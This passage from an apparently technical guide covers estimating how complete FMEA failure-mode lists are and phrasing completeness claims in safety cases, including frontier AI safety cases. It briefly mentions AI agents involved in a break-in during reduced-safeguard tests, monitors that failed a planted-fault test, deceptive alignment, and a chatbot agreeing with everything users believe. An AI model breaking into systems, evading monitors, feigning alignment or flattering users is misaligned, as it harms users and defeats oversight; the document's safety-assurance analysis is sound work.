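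The study doesn't report how many of the known failure modes the models would have found by themselves, so it shows that models can extend an expert list, but not that they could replace the experts who wrote it. The models were also poor at ranking. Their agreement with the experts about which failure modes had the higher RPN was 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On average, their RPNs were three times as high as the experts'.

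### Analyzing the system again with STPA

A team can also look for gaps with a different method, such as STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed components. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA to the software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but needed more time. The students were beginners, and the experiment counted requirements rather than failure modes, so it is weak evidence about what an experienced FMEA team would miss.

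Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and her colleagues used it to analyze an aircraft's wheel brakes. Aviation's standard process, which includes FMEA and several other methods, had left out hazards that STPA identified, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found a smaller difference. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, they analyzed a car's forward collision avoidance system with both methods and got similar results. However, they had published their STPA analysis three years before the FMEA, so the two analyses may not have been independent.

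Counts of FMEA and STPA entries can't be compared directly because the two methods produce different things. In one radiosurgery study in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, the FMEA had 132 failure modes, while the STPA had 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. Someone has to match the entries by hand to learn which problems only one method found.

### Estimating the total from two lists

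If two teams make their lists separately, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose team A lists 40 failure modes, team B lists 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team A has found 20 of team B's 50, or 40%. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the failure modes, team A has found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. In general, for lists of length *a* and *b* with *m* entries in common:

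*estimated total = (a × b) ÷ m = (40 × 50) ÷ 20 = 100*

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different failure modes, so about 30 are on neither list.

For the two antibiotic teams, the estimate is (50 × 50) ÷ 17, or about 147 failures. Their lists contain 83 between them, which leaves about 64 missing. The estimate is rough because the lists share only 17 failures, and with so small an overlap, chance alone could move the total by about 40 in either direction.

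The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure mode is equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. In this invented example, each team finds 80% of the obvious failure modes and 10% of the obscure ones:

| Type | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 1 |
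| Total | 150 | 50 | 33 |

The estimated total is (50 × 50) ÷ 33, or about 76. The two lists contain 67 different failure modes, so nine seem to be missing, but 83 actually are. The lists overlap heavily because both teams found the obvious failure modes, and this overlap makes the lists look nearly complete.

Shared blind spots of this kind are common. Both antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses, and the overlap between their lists did not reveal this gap. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from routine practice.

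An analyst should therefore treat the estimate as closer to a minimum than a best guess. Teams with different backgrounds, such as one of developers and one of users, are less likely to share blind spots. An analyst could use a language model as a cheap second team, but it was trained on much of the same published material that the experts have read.

### Estimating new types of failure from a log

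Once a system is in use, a team can estimate how often new types of failure will turn up. Suppose a clinic has logged 200 failures of a contouring network and sorted them by type, and 12 of these failures are the only ones of their type. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then about:

*failures of a type seen once ÷ all failures = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%*

This is the Good-Turing estimate. For 188 of the 200 failures in the log, the other 199 include one of the same type. Each of the remaining 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. If the next failure arises under the same conditions as the first 200, its chance of being new should therefore be about 12 in 200, or 6%.

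The 6% is a share of future failures, not of failure modes. It could come from a few fairly common modes that have not occurred yet, or from hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also does not account for severity.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the pooled radiotherapy lists, with entries in place of logged failures. The six most common failure modes account for 112 of the 579 entries, which leaves 467 for the other 311. At least 155 of those failure modes must appear only once, because two entries for each of the 311 would take 622, which is 155 more than there are. Since 155 is 27% of 579, more than a quarter of the high-risk entries in a similar study at another clinic would probably be new, even though the pool already draws on 54 studies.

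The estimate fails if the use of the system changes. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a retrained network can all cause failures that never occurred under the old conditions. A log of AI agents doing ordinary work would have been little help in estimating the chance of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which took place during tests with reduced safeguards.

Unreported failures also distort the estimate. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which hospital reporting systems detected about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. If staff tend to overlook certain types of failure, such as contours that are slightly too small, the log will make new types seem rarer than they are.

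### What counts as one failure mode

Both estimates depend on how finely the analyst divides failures. In the example with lists of 40 and 50, suppose the analyst decides that ten entries found only on team A's list describe, in different words, the same failures as ten found only on team B's. The overlap rises from 20 to 30, and the estimated total falls from 100 to 67. The lists now contain 60 different failure modes, so about seven seem to be missing instead of 30.

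The estimate from the log is just as sensitive to how the analyst groups failures into types, even though the network stays the same. If the analyst merges the 12 one-off failures into six pairs, the estimated chance of a new type falls from 6% to zero. If the analyst instead splits 20 types that each occurred twice, the log gains 40 one-off failures and the estimate rises to 26%.

In the extreme case, both teams write the single row "incorrect output for some input". The formula then gives a total of one failure mode with none missing, and every logged failure is of a known type. The list would appear complete by both measures, even though it doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another.

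Real comparisons involve similar judgments. Gilmore and Rowbottom's list included "planner produces undeliverable plan", but one of the 13 incidents they counted as unpredicted was a technical fault that produced an undeliverable plan. They had a good reason, since the planner had done nothing wrong, though another analyst might have counted it as predicted.

Analysts can limit this problem by writing the matching rule before they compare the lists. One reasonable rule is that two entries are the same failure mode if the same test or safeguard would deal with both. Someone who wrote neither list should do the matching. Repeating it with a finer rule and a coarser one would show how much the result depends on the rule.

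### Checking the list against later incidents

A team can also stop changing its list on a fixed date and then record what share of later incidents the list covers. This is a fairer test than old reports, which the team may have seen while writing the list. The two steps missing from the ML FMEA were also discovered while it was in use.

A team that has used an incident to extend its list can't use the same incident to test the longer list. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes after reading their 38 reports. This improved the analysis, but they would need new incidents to measure how much.

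A small number of incidents also makes the estimate imprecise. With 13 of 38 incidents unpredicted, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. Even if a new list covered all of the next 30 incidents, up to 10% of future incidents could still be of unlisted types. Severe failures are usually too rare to appear in such a small sample, so the test mainly measures how well the list covers frequent, mild ones.

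### Planting faults on purpose

Someone outside the team can plant faults in a copy of the system to test for failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. In a training pipeline, for example, they could swap the labels for one type of vehicle or change the scale of a sensor's readings. The team writes its FMEA without knowing what the faults are, and the outsider checks how many of them have a row in the FMEA table.

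The calculation resembles the one for two lists. If the team lists 8 of 10 planted faults and 72 other failure modes, the estimated total of real failure modes is 72 ÷ 0.8 = 90, so about 18 are missing. Ten planted faults are too few for a precise estimate, because the team's true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would put the total between 74 and 162.

The team can then run the faulty copy to see whether the checks in the worksheet's detection column work. For example, the monitors in the account-auditing experiment failed such a test.

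Testing a list with planted faults is likely to make it look more complete than it is, because the team can probably think of the same faults as the person who planted them. A harder test would use faults from other companies' incidents that the team hasn't heard about.

A version that takes less work tests the people who review the list. The team deletes ten known failure modes from its worksheet before sending it out, then counts how many the reviewers put back. Six physicists found no substantial discrepancies in the 2019 list for the Radiation Planning Assistant, and this test would have shown how much to trust them. Their finding would be good evidence that few similar failure modes were missing if they had restored nine of the ten deleted rows, but very weak evidence if they had restored only two.

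## Stating the completeness claim in a safety case

After a team has tested its list for gaps, it has to state in the safety case how complete the list is, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe that claim. "The FMEA is complete" is too vague, because it could mean anything from "we filled in every row" to "nothing else can go wrong".

### Where the claim belongs in the argument

A safety case supports a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones. Often the smaller claims support the large one only when combined with a side-claim, which states why they are enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a developer claims it would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims each limit the time one activity takes. The side-claim is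 that no time passes between these activities. If it is false, the shutdown can take more than seven days even when all three smaller claims are true.

In an FMEA, the completeness claim is the side-claim that links the worksheet's rows to the conclusion that the component is acceptably safe. A checklist by Barrett and colleagues gives the example of adding "completeness claims" wherever an argument assumes that its list of relevant cases is complete.

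Smith and colleagues provide argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the component and the hazard. They set out one in full, for outputs that are expected and accurate but still hazardous. It contains two arguments. The first is that each of the component's outputs is either harmless or masked when it crosses a safety threshold, assuming the system can detect the crossing. The second is that the developers have dealt with each generic cause, such as training data that omits a known hazardous condition.

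An unlisted cause weakens only the second strand. A monitor that blocks any steering command above a limit works regardless of what produced the command, but it doesn't protect against errors it can't detect, such as a pedestrian missing from the detector's output.

Another pattern combines the arguments for all four hazard contribution modes into a claim about the whole component. It assumes that managing each mode manages everything the component contributes to the hazards, which Smith and colleagues describe as the reasoning behind FMEA. This assumption holds only if there are no other modes and the component doesn't cause harm by interacting with other components. Smith and colleagues claim neither, so a team that uses the patterns has to write and defend both claims itself.

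Doubt about a side-claim limits confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a reviewer of an argument with seven independent parts needs to be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If the reviewer is only 80% confident that the list of failure modes is complete, the argument can't justify more than 80% confidence in its conclusion, however good the other evidence is.

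### Four claims of rising strength

A completeness claim can take four forms, from weakest to strongest:

1. Examination claim: the team examined every listed unit under every listed category.
2. Known-modes claim: the list includes every failure mode that named sources had reported by a stated date.
3. Residual-rate claim: all unlisted failure modes together occur less often than a stated rate.
4. No-omissions claim: no unlisted failure mode exists.

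The worksheet and the list of units are enough to support an examination claim but nothing stronger, because a worksheet with every row filled in looks the same whether or not a failure mode is missing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite.

To make a known-modes claim, the author needs to name the sources searched, such as failure-mode libraries and incident reports, and give a reason for leaving out any known failure mode. A reviewer can disprove the claim by finding one earlier report in those sources of a failure mode that the author neither listed nor gave a reason for leaving out. This makes it a good claim to put in a safety case, although it puts no limit on failures that nobody has reported.

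A residual-rate claim needs a count of failures, a measure of how much the system was used while they were counted, and a reason to expect similar use in future. It doesn't replace the known-modes claim, because a list could leave out a well-known but very rare failure and still meet the stated rate. If such a failure could kill someone, the safety case should make both claims.

A claim that the list omits no failure modes needs a proof, because no amount of testing can establish it. Such a proof is possible by logic alone for a category such as "incorrect output for some input", but the result is trivial. The table shows which claims are realistic for a useful list. An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads in daylight.

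| Claim | Resistor network | Perception model with a defined operating domain | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Yes, from the drawing | Yes | Yes, but the analyst chose the units |
| Known modes | Yes, from a library | Yes, from tests and incident reports | Yes, but it dates quickly |
| Residual rate | Yes, from counts of past failures | Provisionally, until there are records from real use | Only for a narrow use with good records |
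| No omissions | No | No, except for a very narrow question | No |

In an invented example, a network has 20 resistors that each fail twice per billion hours, for a total of 40 failures. A library's raw data cover 600 resistor failures, 12 of which the compilers couldn't assign to any listed mode. If the analyst counts all 12 as unlisted, they make up 2% of failures, so the network should have about 0.8 unlisted failures per billion hours. The analyst needs the raw data for this calculation because the published percentages exclude the unassigned failures and add up to 100% without them.

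The National Academies point out that a perception system on public roads will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operating domain. Developers can hold back some unusual objects during training to test whether the system recognizes them as new. The test predicts performance in service only if those objects are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A residual-rate claim made before release therefore depends on an untested assumption.

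A general-purpose model has no single operating domain to measure. A hospital could still make a residual-rate claim about a model that answers questions about the hospital's policies, if it recorded the questions and checked the answers, but that rate wouldn't apply when the same model writes code.

### Giving unlisted failures their own term

A template for automated driving shows how to include unlisted failures in a calculation. In it, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the crash rate of a car to the error rate of one perception component:

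*γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …*

*γ* is the highest acceptable probability of a crash caused by the component's errors. Each numbered term is the share of that risk allotted to one hazardous pattern, which combines a driving situation with the error sequences that could cause a crash in it. The residual, *γ_res*, is the share for crashes that no pattern covers. Omitting this term amounts to setting it to zero.

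Salay and colleagues suggest that the residual could be based on a US list of situations that lead to crashes. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They say this assumes that data on human drivers apply to automated cars and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter. The first assumption is doubtful, since an automated car could crash in situations that people handle easily. The 0.6% is a share of crashes, so the analyst has to multiply it by a crash rate to get a residual rate.

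The template also requires a no-omissions claim for each pattern, which states that no other errors could cause a crash in that situation. Evidence for this can come from FMEA, or from simulating random drives and checking that every crash contains the pattern. In the template's worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes ten frames a second. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash then requires the car to go another five frames without braking. Fewer than 14 missed frames therefore can't cause a crash. This proof is possible because the question is so narrow, and the proof covers only missed detections.

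Testing on recorded drives gave an upper limit of about one crash in 10,000 approaches. At the assumed rate of one approach every 500 meters, this allows a crash every 5,000 kilometers. That would be far too many for a real service, but the calculation uses pessimistic values at several steps. Nearly 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed vehicles slightly less often there (4.5% of frames, compared with 5.2% elsewhere). The test included only 67 crowded frames, so the limit includes a large allowance for chance. More testing in crowded scenes could lower it without any change to the detector.

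The calculation also treats missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one in a single frame will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognized 1 in 1,000 vehicles (an invented figure), it would fail in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. Because the example covers only one pattern, they don't quantify the residual, so there is no total for the component.

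### A claim drafted in full

The following residual-rate claim is for a pedestrian detector on a slow shuttle bus (all details are invented):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hazardous errors of types not on the list occur less than once per 1,000 hours of driving, at 95% confidence |
| System | Detector version 4.2, on shuttles with a top speed of 25 km/h and a safety driver |
| Operating domain | One 8-kilometer route, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain |
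| List | FMEA revision 7, closed on September 1, 2025 |
| Hazardous error | One that would make the shuttle hit someone, or brake hard enough to throw a standing passenger, if the safety driver did nothing |
| Assumptions | Traffic and pedestrians stay much the same; reviewers notice every hazardous error; nobody tries to deceive the detector |
| Evidence | In recordings of 3,000 hours of driving after the list closed, two reviewers who had not written it found 46 hazardous errors and matched each one to a row |
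| Reopened by | A new detector version, camera, route or timetable, or any unlisted hazardous error |

The rate is the usual upper bound for a test with no failures, which here means no unlisted errors in 3,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). The claim covers only unlisted errors. The 46 listed errors occurred about once every 65 hours, and the safety case needs separate evidence that the shuttle's other safeguards handle them.

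A defeater is a doubt that would undo a claim if it proved correct. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, all of which could affect the shuttle:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If the detector had missed someone crouching to tie a shoe, and no row covered this, the 3,000 hours would contain one unlisted error. They would then support a limit of only about one in 630 hours.
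- An undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. If the reviewers found only half of the errors that someone had planted in the recordings, the 3,000 hours would count as roughly 1,500, and the limit would be one in 500 hours.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. If a school opened on the route, the recordings could be accurate but no longer represent the people the shuttle meets.

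Another undercutting defeater is an overly broad row, such as "misses a pedestrian", which matches every missed person. Whoever checks the claim should therefore read some of the 46 matches and ask whether the safeguard in the matching row would have dealt with the actual error.

The list of doubts, or defeaters, can be incomplete too. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) observe that the search for defeaters has no standard structure, and they classify real ones for others to reuse. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the safety case, and by outsiders. They argue that developers are motivated to find their own system safe, so they need opponents who are motivated to find flaws. They cite a case in which outside reviewers discovered that a missile defense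 system was at risk of launching by accident.

### What safety cases for frontier models accept as evidence

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that frontier developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain of having found every significant risk. A systematic method would make an examination claim much easier to check, but wouldn't show how often unlisted hazards occur.

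Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier safety case should identify, and ask who should decide. One definition they discuss counts only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A list of hazardous events could be complete by that definition and still omit a chatbot that harms users psychologically by agreeing with everything they believe.

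In their own example, Feakins and colleagues argue that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact because its developers have controlled two hazardous events. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The evidence comes from development, deployment and monitoring after release. They chose the two events as illustrations, so a developer who reused the argument would need a side-claim that no other event could cause a catastrophe.

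They also recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and what was done about it, and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This makes someone accountable, but a risk owner can't judge the size of a risk that nobody has identified. Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so they may rely on monitoring after release. The risk owner then has to assess the risk that monitoring will miss something, again without knowing what the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from unforeseen harm.

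These researchers mostly accept expert judgment, outside criticism and monitoring as evidence that a list of hazards is good enough. Such evidence can support a dated known-modes claim, but not the claim that a developer has identified all catastrophic risks.

### A reviewer's questions, in order

1. What are the units? The reviewer should ask where the list of units came from and whether an outsider could reproduce it. Anyone can rebuild a list of resistors from the drawing. If a team made up its own list of capabilities, the author should claim only that the team examined those capabilities.
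2. What lies outside them? Connections between parts, users, other companies' systems and groups of agents acting together are common omissions. The author should list what the analysis leaves out and say which other analysis covers it.
3. Who defined failure? A developer, a doctor and a patient may set different limits. If the developer set them alone, the reviewer should look for harms that fall just below the threshold.
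4. Where did the failure modes come from? Counts of past failures can support a residual-rate claim, whereas a brainstorming session can't. The National Academies treat agreement between independent teams as an important sign that requirements are valid. It is weaker evidence for a list of failures, since the two hospital teams that analyzed antibiotics both overlooked omitted doses.
5. What did anyone find after the list closed? "Nothing" is good news only if someone was looking. The reviewer should ask how many hours of use the team examined, who examined them, and how many planted faults they caught. If a list hasn't changed after a year of heavy use, the likeliest reason is that nobody compared it with the incidents.
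6. What change reopens the claim? In the template by Salay and colleagues, retraining the detector affects only the measured error rates, so the team can keep the rest of the argument. This saves a lot of work, but a change elsewhere in the car can matter more. If new tracking software lost a vehicle after five missed frames instead of nine, ten missed frames could cause a crash instead of 14. A retrained detector might also start to make errors that the example assumed away, such as placing the stopped vehicle in the wrong lane. The team should therefore compare the new model's errors with the list as well as count them.
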